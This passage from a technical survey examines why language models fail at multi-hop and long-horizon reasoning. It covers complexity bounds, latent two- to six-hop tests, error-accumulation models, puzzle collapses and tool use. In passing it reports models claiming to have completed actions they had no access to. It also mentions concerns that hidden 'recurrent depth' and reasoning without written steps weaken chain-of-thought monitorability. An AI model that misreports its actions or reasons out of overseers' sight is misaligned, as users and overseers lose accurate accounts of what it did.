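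A prompt at this limit contains more than 10,000 facts, while the Chopin question needs only two, so the theorem can't explain the wrong birthday. Peng and colleagues also collected errors on other small examples, but they call this evidence anecdotal.

Real models also have dozens of layers, which removes the obstacle in principle. One layer can fetch the name Isaac, and a later layer can use it to look up his father. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their bound does not hold for models with several layers, although they suspect that deeper models share the weakness. In *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024), Zubić, Soldá and colleagues proved a similar bound for one layer of a state space model, an alternative design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary of fixed size. They conjecture that no fixed number of these layers can handle arbitrarily long chains of lookups.

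### Limits for a fixed number of layers

The main limit on deeper transformers comes from circuit theory, which *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys. A circuit is a network of simple logic gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve if the number of gates grows at most polynomially with input length. A majority gate outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1.

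A transformer has a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision, so a TC⁰ circuit can reproduce anything it computes in a single pass. With a longer prompt, the model does more work in parallel, but it can't carry out a longer sequence of dependent steps.

Proving that a particular task lies beyond this limit is harder. Peng and colleagues approach the question by considering how much memory a program needs to simulate a transformer. It needs little more than a few counters to keep its place in the prompt, since it can recompute the values from earlier layers instead of storing them. For a prompt of a million tokens, each counter takes about 20 bits. Complexity theorists use the name L for the class of problems that a program can solve with memory that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length.

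A second class, NL, contains the problems that such a program could solve if it could also guess and always guessed correctly. One example is whether someone in a huge family tree is an ancestor of someone else. The program could climb from child to parent, guessing the correct parent each time and remembering only the current person. If L and NL are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer every question of this kind in a single pass. Most complexity theorists believed that they are different, but nobody had proved it when Peng and colleagues wrote. Their argument that such a transformer can't work out the output of every circuit similarly assumes that L differs from P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. Even if both assumptions are true, the failures begin only above some unknown problem size.

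Counting letters and multiplying long numbers are both in TC⁰, so the TC⁰ limit explains neither V3's answer about the Ds nor a wrong 12-digit product. Complexity theorists have also long known constant-depth circuits for addition, so Yuan and colleagues appear to be mistaken in listing multi-digit addition among the things that fixed-depth transformers can't compute. Errors on short words and sums are more likely to happen because the model failed to learn a method that its layers could in principle carry out.

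Earlier impossibility results have also mattered little in practice. In 2020, Hahn proved that transformers can't recognise whether a phrase contains an even number of negations. Peng and colleagues note that this proof seems to apply only to unrealistically long inputs, and other researchers have since shown that some transformers do the task reliably at all practical lengths.

### How written steps help

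Every token a model writes becomes part of the input for its next pass. Once it has written that Jacob's father was Isaac, it needs only one more lookup, for Isaac's father, and Isaac's name is already in the text. Writing therefore lets a model with a fixed number of layers carry out any number of steps in sequence.

Yuan and colleagues report how the range of solvable problems grows with the number of written steps, for a prompt of *N* tokens.

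| Written steps | What a fixed-depth transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *N* | Slightly more |
| About *N* | All regular languages, which are patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise in one reading |
| *T* | Anything that a circuit with *T* gates can compute |

The last row gives a rough estimate of the thinking budget a problem needs. If a method takes *T* elementary operations, about *T* written steps are enough. A 12-digit product would take a few hundred steps by the school method. These results show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

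Peng and colleagues also proved that some problems require many steps. If a question applies the same function over and over, as in "the father of the father of the father", a single layer needs a number of written steps that grows at least in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}}$$

For the layer described earlier, *Hdp* is 65,536, so with the constants in the proof, the formula doesn't require even one full step until the list has hundreds of millions of entries. In practice, one written step per lookup is a more useful estimate.

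*A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) derives another limit on accuracy from the limited amount of information a model can output at once. In its experiments with questions that combine scattered pieces of evidence, accuracy fell sharply close to the point the theory predicted. Splitting each question across several model calls worked better.

A model that can do more in each pass can also reason further in the same number of written steps. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) points out that a model that makes two lookups per step instead of one could in principle reason twice as far. So it matters how many lookups current models can make before they write anything.

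### Two-fact questions without thinking

Researchers call each lookup a hop. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reviews the well-established result that models often get a two-hop question wrong even though they can answer each half separately. In some of these cases, the activations show that the model found the linking fact, such as the name of Jacob's father, but its later layers often didn't use that fact.

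A model can answer correctly without joining two facts, because its training data may have stated the combined fact or it may have guessed well from one half of the question. Researchers can rule out these possibilities by teaching a model invented facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o learned invented facts through fine-tuning and failed to join two of them in a single pass. They could join an invented fact to a real one, which suggests that the difficulty came partly from how they had learned the facts.

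Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, used questions that combine real facts in ways unlikely to appear in training data. For example, to name the element whose atomic number equals Tesla's age at death, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt chose the questions so that always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

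| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model Greenblatt tested did no better than chance on four hops, or only slightly better. The Gemini figures are less certain because that model's thinking can't be switched off. Greenblatt started the model's reply for it and marked any response that returned thinking as wrong. This may have lowered the scores, but there is also a small chance that unreported thinking raised them.

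The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with meaningless filler, the numbers from 1 to 300, after the question. Without the filler, Gemini's scores fell from 60% to 46% on two-hop questions and from 34% to 18% on three-hop questions. The filler gives the model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but it contains no intermediate results and adds no layers, so it can't lengthen the sequence of steps the model carries out. Some of the errors without filler must therefore have had a cause other than the fixed number of layers.

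Greenblatt also tested joining facts separately from recalling them. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4 when answering from memory. But when the prompt included a table of the possible facts for each hop, and repeated the tables and the question, Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. The tables make the task easier, since the model only has to match strings. Still, the composition theorem describes this same setting, with both functions listed in the prompt, and the model handled it well at this size. Its main difficulty seems to have been recalling one fact from its weights in time to use it for the next.

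The order of the lookups matters too. Opus 4.5 correctly added uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death in all 128 attempts. It can look up those two numbers in parallel. It failed in all 128 attempts to name the element whose atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube, which requires another lookup after the addition.

Smaller models can struggle even when the prompt supplies every fact they need. *Physics of Language Models* tested models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, matched each person with someone else born the same year, and asked for the birth year of one of those others. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Only the largest transformers reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of their advantage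 over guessing.

With three entries per list, $n \log_2 n$ is less than 5 bits, compared with a limit of 66,048 for one layer of the size described above. These models had more than enough capacity for the task, so they must have failed to learn how to do it in a single pass. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that larger models trained on more data may do well, and Greenblatt's results support this.

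The newest models can make longer chains of lookups. In September 2026, Subramani wrote 24 prompts and ran each at least 20 times on both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol (*GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*). The instructions told the models to answer with their first token, and OpenAI's software reported no thinking tokens in any of the 540 samples per model. Four of the prompts asked for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and each prompt identified the city less directly than the one before.

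| Description of the city | Hops | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital furthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The capital furthest down the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

Subramani puts the limit at roughly four or five hops for Astra and two or three for Sol. The test was informal and used few prompts, and the table includes some that Subramani chose because Sol did badly on them. But Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts. One of the hops is a letter count, so Astra can count the letters in at least one short surname without spelling it out. Both models failed all 20 attempts at another task, which was to work out a cipher from one example and decode a new message.

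Subramani ran the test after early signs that Astra could solve, without writing any steps, competition mathematics problems that take people about 30 minutes. Earlier models had managed problems that take people two to three minutes. Subramani first suspected that Astra had seen the problems in training, but thought this less likely after it also did well on the newly written questions.

Researchers disagree about the reason for the improvement. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) covers reports that the model sends information through the same layers more than once. Such looping would allow more steps in sequence, and Subramani thinks it also gives the model several chances to recall a fact. Subramani says that OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model, not looping, and that the longest sequence of computations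 in a pass is at most about twice GPT-4's. OpenAI's own research is consistent with both explanations. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without written steps when pretraining makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes also help.

### The cause of a particular wrong answer

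The theorems support the prediction that a model with a fixed number of layers that can't write intermediate text must fail on some tasks once the input is large enough, although for several layers this depends on the unproved assumptions. The prediction doesn't cover the same model when it can write out steps, and it doesn't identify the cause of any one error. The errors researchers have observed mostly involve a handful of facts, far below the sizes at which the composition bound applies.

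Peng and colleagues present their result as a root cause of hallucinations, but it can explain only why a model names the wrong man as Jacob's grandfather, not why it shows no sign of doubt.

Finding the cause of a wrong answer takes several prompts. Suppose a model, answering without writing out steps, names the wrong element when asked which one has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. A tester can first ask for Tesla's age at death and for element 86 in separate questions. If the model gets either one wrong, a missing or unrecalled fact is enough to explain the error. If it reliably gets both right, the tester can put the two facts in the prompt, among others of the same kind, and repeat the original question. If the answer is still wrong, the model has trouble combining facts even when they are in the prompt. If the answer is right, the model probably couldn't recall one of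 the facts when it needed it.

Switching thinking on may well produce the right element, which would show that the error belonged to the setup without written steps. These checks are still needed because thinking also helps models recall single facts, so the right answer wouldn't show whether the model had failed to recall a fact or failed to join two that it had recalled.

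## Do failures on long problems show a missing ability or accumulated small errors?

Writing out steps lets a model solve problems that it can't solve in a single pass, but models still fail when a problem takes hundreds of steps. They may never have learned a general method and only recognise pieces that resemble their training data, or they may know the method but occasionally make mistakes. Suppose a model multiplies two 12-digit numbers by the school method and gets each of the 144 single-digit multiplications right 99% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all of them right only about 24% of the time ($0.99^{144} \approx 0.24$), even though it knows how to multiply. A model that lacks the method needs more training, but occasional mistakes can be addressed by splitting the work into shorter pieces or checking each step.

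### Multiplication as pattern matching

Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) argued in *Faith and Fate* that models fail on long problems because they lack a method for solving them. They tested models on multiplication, on logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and on choosing numbers from a list to get the largest sum without taking two neighbours. For each problem they drew a computation graph, in which arrows show how each intermediate value is produced from earlier ones. The graph for 7 × 49 starts with 7 × 9 = 63, which gives the written digit 3 and the carried 6. The 6 is added to 7 × 4 to get 34, and writing the 3 after 34 gives the answer, 343.

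GPT-4 got 59% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and its accuracy fell towards zero on larger ones. To test whether training would help, Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it was trained on but failed on larger ones, even when the training examples showed every step. Models sometimes learn a general rule long after their accuracy has levelled off, so the researchers kept training past that point, at a cost of $50,000 for one run, but GPT-3 still didn't learn one.

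The written working also showed signs of memorised patterns. Correctly answered problems contained more sub-calculations seen in training than wrongly answered ones. When multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a problem size left out of training, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working with at least one error.

But some of the evidence in *Faith and Fate* fits accumulated small errors equally well. Dziri and colleagues separated local errors, where a model gets a step wrong from correct inputs, from propagation errors, where it does the step correctly on inputs that were already wrong. Propagation errors were usually more common, so the models could mostly do single steps. Dziri and colleagues also proved that if each step has a fixed, independent chance of error, the chance of a fully correct answer shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The failure on problem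 sizes not seen in training is stronger evidence that the models lack a method, because small errors alone should lower accuracy gradually rather than suddenly at the edge of the training data.

That argument applies to GPT-3 as it was trained. In *Sketchpad*, GPT-6.1 Sol made no errors when multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits, so not all transformers share the limit.

### The collapse on puzzles

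Two years later, thinking models had changed what long written reasoning could do, and a group at Apple tested them on puzzles whose size it could adjust. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
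- In Checkers Jumping, *n* red and *n* blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space, in $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- In River Crossing, *n* actors and their agents cross in a small boat, and no actor may be near another agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each made 25 attempts at every size, and a simulator checked every move. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond some size every model's accuracy dropped to nearly zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. Near that point the models also began to use fewer thinking tokens, although most had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general problem-solving ability.

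Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt for the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, and the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes as before. The researchers took this as a sign that the models can't follow logical steps. The result fits accumulated small errors at least as well, since a model that already knows the method gains little from reading it again.

Failures on River Crossing are harder to explain by accumulated small errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but it failed on River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11. It typically produced only about four valid moves on that puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few worked examples of the larger River Crossing puzzles.

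### Output limits, impossible puzzles and answers as code

The most damaging reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), pointed out that the original tests counted models as failing River Crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases in a revision and added that most models already failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

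*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable cases. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs in a boat for three. The difficulty of this puzzle therefore depends less on the number of moves than on how few of the possible moves lead to a solution.

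Lawsen also argued that the models reached their output limit or stopped early. A Tower of Hanoi solution takes about 10 tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 disks but not 13, and some models wrote that they were cutting the list short to avoid a long answer. This can't explain most of the collapse, which starts well below those limits, as Lawsen concedes. Shojaee and colleagues found that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, and it still failed at around eight disks. Their result is evidence against output length as the cause, but not against accumulated small errors, because the model still had to get 255 moves right in a row. At 99% accuracy per move, it would do that about 8% of the time.

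Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. They nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials. The programs show that the models know the rule, or at least remember a textbook program, but not that they could apply the rule 32,767 times without running code.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether unlucky sampling caused the collapse. At a temperature of zero, DeepSeek-R1 failed completely at eight disks, compared with 18.2% success under ordinary sampling, so random sampling was not the main cause. But small errors can also accumulate without random sampling.

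### A formula for accumulated errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose how small errors could accumulate until a model fails on a long problem. Each step of a repetitive task depends on only a few tokens. Adding two digits, for example, requires only those digits and a carry. The model's attention should ignore everything else, but it gives irrelevant tokens a little weight, and the resulting errors add up over a long text. Before the model writes a token, its last layer produces a list of numbers, and in this account the model picks the token whose own list is closest. The closest token is still the right one when the error is small, but once the error passes a threshold τ, the model picks a wrong token.

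Raju and Netrapalli assume that the largest error during a task has *q* components, each normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of σ*c*, where *c* is the length of the task. The answer is right if the squares of these components add up to less than τ². The probability of this is

$$a = \frac{\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}\right)}, \qquad \gamma(s,y) = \int_0^y t^{s-1}e^{-t}\,dt$$

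The symbols are as follows.

- *a* is accuracy, the share of problems answered without a single error.
- *c* is the length of the task, in digits, list items or moves.
- *r* is the noise rate, equal to $q\sigma^2/\tau^2$. It measures how fast errors grow compared with the threshold.
- *q* is the number of directions an error can take, roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one.
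- Γ(*s*) is the same integral as γ(*s*, *y*), but taken to infinity.

For *q* = 2, the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table uses *r* = 0.0001. Its last column instead assumes that every step has the same independent chance of error, chosen to match the formula's accuracy at length 100.

| Length *c* | $1/(rc^2)$ | Accuracy from the formula | Accuracy with a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
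| 50 | 4 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 1 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 0.25 | 22% | 40% |

The formula gives almost perfect accuracy on short tasks and then a steep fall. For very long tasks, $y = q/(2rc^2)$ is close to zero, so $e^{-t}$ is close to 1 throughout the integral and $\gamma(s,y) \approx y^s/s$. With *s* = *q*/2, this gives

$$a \approx \frac{1}{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}+1\right)}\left(\frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)^{q/2} \propto c^{-q}$$

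For *q* = 2, doubling the length of a very long task cuts accuracy to about a quarter. The paper's main text gives an exponent twice as large, but the appendix matches this derivation.

Shojaee and colleagues plotted accuracy against the number of disks, and each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so a gradual decline can look like a collapse. With the same *q* and *r*, accuracy is almost 100% at five disks, 92% at six, 46% at seven, 14% at eight and 4% at nine.

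### Tests of the formula

Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 about 200,000 prompts, with thinking on and without code. The eight tasks were reversing a list, applying a chain of simple formulas, the list-sum problem from *Faith and Fate*, the Tower of Hanoi, ordinary addition, addition by a prescribed method, binary addition, and multiplying 7,869 by increasingly long numbers.

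The Tower of Hanoi prompt gave an explicit rule for finding each move and asked for the first *c* moves with 10 disks. The disks had shuffled labels, so a memorised solution would not work. Accuracy fell much as Shojaee and colleagues had reported, and the formula fitted the fall. According to the fit, accuracy drops to 50% at about 130 moves for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37 for DeepSeek-R1.

The formula also described most of the other results well, while one that assumed a constant chance of error per token did not. This good fit is still limited evidence for the mechanism, because Raju and Netrapalli did not observe stray attention inside the models. The data are also not enough to determine how errors add up, since replacing *c*² with *c*, which would be correct for uncorrelated errors, fits equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer *c*² because it gives values of *q* that are easier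 to interpret.

Changing the prompt provides better evidence, because labelling each digit with its place should reduce the errors if stray attention causes them. Raju and Netrapalli told Gemini 2.5 Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, in which the digit in the hundreds place becomes the coefficient of *x*², then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. On the fitted curves, the length at which Flash got half the products right rose from about 8 digits to 17, past the 12 digits that Gemini 2.5 Pro managed with the school method. This involved no training, so Flash already had the ability it needed for those products. The labels may not account for all of the improvement, since the new prompt also told the model to check its conversions carefully.

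### Switching methods

The formula failed completely only for ordinary addition by Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli assume that a model uses the same method at every length, and they suspected that Gemini was switching between several. They wrote a prompt that prescribed seven steps, from splitting the numbers into digits to carrying the tens, and left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering a learned shortcut. With this prompt, the results for Gemini and the other two models fit the formula.

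Prescribing a method restored the smooth pattern, but this does not show that Gemini became more accurate. The evidence for switching methods is also indirect, because Raju and Netrapalli inferred it from the fit and did not compare the methods Gemini actually used. Still, switching could help explain another result. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first wrong move before move 50 with 12 disks, but only after more than 100 moves with 10 disks. Switching would account for this difference, which neither a fixed limit nor steady noise predicts.

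If a model can use a good method but sometimes picks a poor one, its error resembles a failure to recall a stored fact. A tester can check for this by prescribing one method for problems of different lengths. If the answers become reliably right, the original error was not a capability error, and a better prompt is enough to fix it.

### What each account predicts

The two accounts differ in what a tester should see.

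| | Missing ability | Accumulated small errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy as problems grow | A sudden drop at some size | A smooth decline, predictable from shorter problems |
| Where errors occur | Repeatedly at the same steps | Spread across many steps |
| Lengths not seen in training | Failure | Success at a rate that falls with length |

Researchers have reported both smooth declines and sudden collapses. *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) hypothesizes that every prompt has a critical length of reasoning beyond which accuracy suddenly collapses. The disk example shows that a smooth decline can easily look like a collapse, so the shape alone is weak evidence unless the tester measures length in steps and tries many lengths.

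The chance of a slip can also rise during a task, which makes the decline steeper. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task needs no planning or outside facts. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B almost always got the first turn right, but by turn 15 fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors. The more wrong totals Sinha and colleagues inserted into the earlier answers, the worse the models did at turn 100, even though a step counted as right if the model added correctly to a wrong total. Larger models had the same weakness, but Qwen3 models with thinking on did not.

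Sinha and colleagues also calculated how much small improvements matter. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a model completes a task of length *H* half the time when

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

At 99% accuracy per step, *H* is 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is 693. A tenfold difference in the length of task a model can complete may therefore reflect a difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step. In tests that asked for many additions in one turn, GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could do 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could do 120. The largest models tested without written steps failed beyond six additions.

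Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, provide the most direct evidence on whether errors repeat. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for each move in a separate call that contained only the current position, so earlier mistakes in the text could not cause later ones. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on every step. On Checkers Jumping, o4-mini made almost no errors on most steps, but with 12 or more checkers a side, it was wrong more than half the time on a few steps.

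Taking a majority vote among several answers corrects independent errors, but not a wrong answer that the model gives most of the time. If a model errs 8% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of 11 answers is wrong about once in 12,000 steps. If it gives the same wrong answer 55% of the time, the majority is wrong 63% of the time, and adding votes raises that rate. With 12 checkers a side, voting raised o4-mini's success from 0% to only 16%. Pushkin and Abbé then had the model predict eight moves ahead wherever its answers disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions, which raised success to 56%.

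The errors at the hard steps were systematic, yet the model could often avoid them when it looked further ahead, so neither account fits well. The hard steps also differed between models, so a second model may get past a step where the first is stuck.

Repeated errors on the same problem don't always rule out accumulated noise. In Raju and Netrapalli's account, the noise comes from the model's fixed weights and the particular input, so a model could get one sum wrong every time but get other sums of the same length right. A tester therefore needs many problems of each length, as well as repeated attempts at one of them.

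The evidence on new lengths is the least conclusive. GPT-3 failed on sizes it had not been trained on, while the accuracy of the later models in Raju and Netrapalli's tests declined smoothly over a wide range of lengths. But only the developers know which lengths those later models were trained on.

Most of these experiments gave models a method to follow. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) looks at models that must form their own plans, and traces their failures to short-sighted early choices that later steps make worse. Models that compared where their options could lead before each choice recovered much more often. Such an early choice is not a random slip, and checking whether each move is legal would not catch it.

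### Long tasks in 2026

Old failures on puzzles do not show a general limit on reasoning, and some of the evidence for such a limit is out of date. Yuan and colleagues cite GPT-5.2 Pro's score of 29.2% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as a sign that exact reasoning is hard for these models. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In October 2026, AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about the limits of approximation, as Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026).

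Models still often fail at long practical tasks. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models on computer tasks split into successive segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed an average of 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, these rates compound to 47% and 16%. The average is defined to compound this way, so these figures don't show that the failures were independent.

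Failures seem to cluster on particular tasks. Of the 90 tasks that all six models attempted, 29 were not passed by any model. Overall pass rates ranged from 17% to 47%. If every task were equally hard and the models failed independently, we would expect at most about 13 tasks that no model passed. Some tasks must therefore contain parts that are hard for all six models. This differs from Checkers Jumping, where the hard steps varied from model to model.

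Partial progress is common too. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed 32 of 77 tasks, and several weaker models got a long way into tasks they didn't finish. On tasks that involved rebuilding software, half of GPT-5.6 Sol's early commands repeated a previous one, compared with 28% for GPT-6 Astra, which solved such tasks in fewer steps. That much repetition suggests that a model can also struggle because it loses track of what it has already done, although some repetition is sensible, such as rerunning a test after a change.

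The software around a model can change how abruptly its scores fall as problems get longer. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models wrote code for 3D scenes in which one event has to set off the next. On one set of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1's scores dropped sharply at around five steps. When the same model worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming software, its scores declined more gradually, though they still fell to about a fifth of their starting level by 13 steps. A tester who had tried only the first setup could easily have mistaken the sharp drop at five steps for a limit of the model.

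## When does a task need a calculator, code interpreter or search tool?

A task can need a tool because the information it requires is in neither the model's weights nor its prompt, because an exact computation is too long to do reliably in text, or because the task involves reading or changing something outside the model. An error caused by a missing tool is a capability error for that setup and may disappear once the model has the tool.

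Today's exchange rate is information that a model lacks and can't work out by reasoning. A search tool can supply it, or the user can paste it into the prompt. If the user then asks the model to exchange 500 dollars for euros, the model also needs access to a bank account. Without that access, the only accurate answer is that it can't make the exchange, though some models claim to have completed such actions anyway.

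Whether a 12-digit product needs a calculator depends on the model. GPT-6.1 Sol doesn't need one, but a small model that answers immediately does.

Some models can't do computations beyond a certain length on their own. Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, studied state space models, whose memory has a fixed size. That memory has a limited number of states, while the number of possible sums grows with the length of the numbers. Beyond some length, the model must therefore get nearly all sums wrong, however much it writes. A single calculator call doesn't help, because the model can't hold a long result in memory while copying it out. Repeated calls do help. A model that learned to read and write an external memory a little at a time could add 1,000-digit numbers after training on sums of up to five digits. Transformers can look back at everything they have written,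 so in principle they can do any practical calculation in text and need a calculator only because they make mistakes.

### Testing by substitution

A tester can find out whether a missing tool caused an error by supplying the tool, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the error goes away. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, did this with a calculator and a search engine. Each model answered every question without the tool, then with an obligation to use it, and then with a free choice. If $s_{\text{without}}(x)$ and $s_{\text{forced}}(x)$ are the scores on question *x* in the first two conditions, the benefit of the tool is

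$$\Delta(x) = s_{\text{forced}}(x) - s_{\text{without}}(x)$$

For a question with a single right answer, Δ is 1 if the tool corrected a wrong answer, −1 if it made a right answer wrong and 0 if it made no difference. The tester has to make the model call the tool, because a calculator would look useless if the model didn't use it.

These are the results for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and for the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

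| Task | Tool | GPT-OSS-120B, without | GPT-OSS-120B, forced | Llama 3.2 3B, without | Llama 3.2 3B, forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squaring a number of 4–40 digits | Calculator | 11% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplying several short numbers | Calculator | 90% | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Word problems with large numbers | Calculator | 66% | 64% | 18% | 2% |
| Short factual questions | Search | 38% | 76% | 17% | 65% |

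The calculator removed all of GPT-OSS-120B's errors on the squares, so those were arithmetic errors. It didn't help with the word problems, where most of the remaining errors probably came from choosing the wrong calculation. Llama 3.2 3B did worse with a calculator than without one because it often failed to use it properly. So an error that remains when a model has a tool doesn't prove that the tool was unnecessary.

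An error that disappears when the model gets a tool doesn't prove that the tool was necessary either. Wu and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens. The numbers to be squared had 22 digits on average, and squaring a 22-digit number by the school method takes 484 single-digit multiplications, which won't fit within that limit. The 11% therefore describes GPT-OSS-120B with a very small token budget, and a larger thinking budget might have fixed some of the errors without a calculator. A tester who wants to know whether the calculator is necessary has to try a larger budget as well as the calculator.

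A stronger model can also use the right tool badly. *Learning How to Use Tools, Not Just When* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of dividing 1000! by 800! × 2!, where passing the whole expression to Python caused an overflow error. Cancelling the common factors first gave a calculation that Python could finish. Another problem was to find the first 10-digit prime in the digits of π. Working step by step, the model checked one group of digits at a time until it ran out of space, while a short program that scanned the digits found 5926535897.

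### Running code or simulating it

Leaving calculation to a program became popular in 2023. Program-aided language models wrote the steps for solving a problem as Python code, and Toolformer learned when to call tools such as a calculator. But with a code interpreter, the model writes code instead of words and a computer works out the result, so two things change at once.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated these two changes by having models solve each problem in three ways:

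- The model reasoned in words and was not allowed to write code.
- The model wrote a Python program, then worked through it in text to predict its output.
- A computer ran that same program.

One study tested six models on 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, including arithmetic, sorting, finding shortest paths and hard optimisation. Each model attempted every problem three times. Reasoning in words gave the right answer 17.21% of the time, simulating code 17.37%, and running the code 48.84%. The difference between words and simulated code is too small to distinguish from chance, so the improvement came from running the code rather than from writing it.

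Because the simulated program and the program that ran were the same, their results can be combined to diagnose each error.

| | Running the code gave the right answer | Running the code gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| The model's simulation was right | 15.76%: no error | 1.61%: the model made up for bad code, or ignored it |
| The model's simulation was wrong | 33.08%: an error of execution | 49.55%: an error of method or translation |

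Running the code corrected the answer in 33.08% of cases and made it wrong in 1.61%, a net gain of 31.47 percentage points. Even when the program was correct, the model simulated it incorrectly about two-thirds of the time (33.08/48.84). In these cases the model had written a program that solved the problem but couldn't execute it in text, so a code interpreter is the right remedy.

A code interpreter doesn't help when the program is wrong. The model may have chosen a bad method or made a mistake translating the problem into Python. Of the programs that failed, about 70% ran but returned a wrong answer, 12% crashed, 9% had syntax errors and 9% took too long. A syntax error points to a translation mistake, and a program that takes too long often points to a bad method. A wrong answer could come from either. To find out which, the tester can ask the model to describe its method in words and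 then check whether the program follows it.

The 49.55% may include some errors of execution, because a model that wrote a wrong program might also have failed to simulate a right one. It also includes ten tasks on which every model scored zero in all three ways. At least one of them involved sorting, which Python can do in one line, so the models may have misunderstood the task or given their answers in the wrong format.

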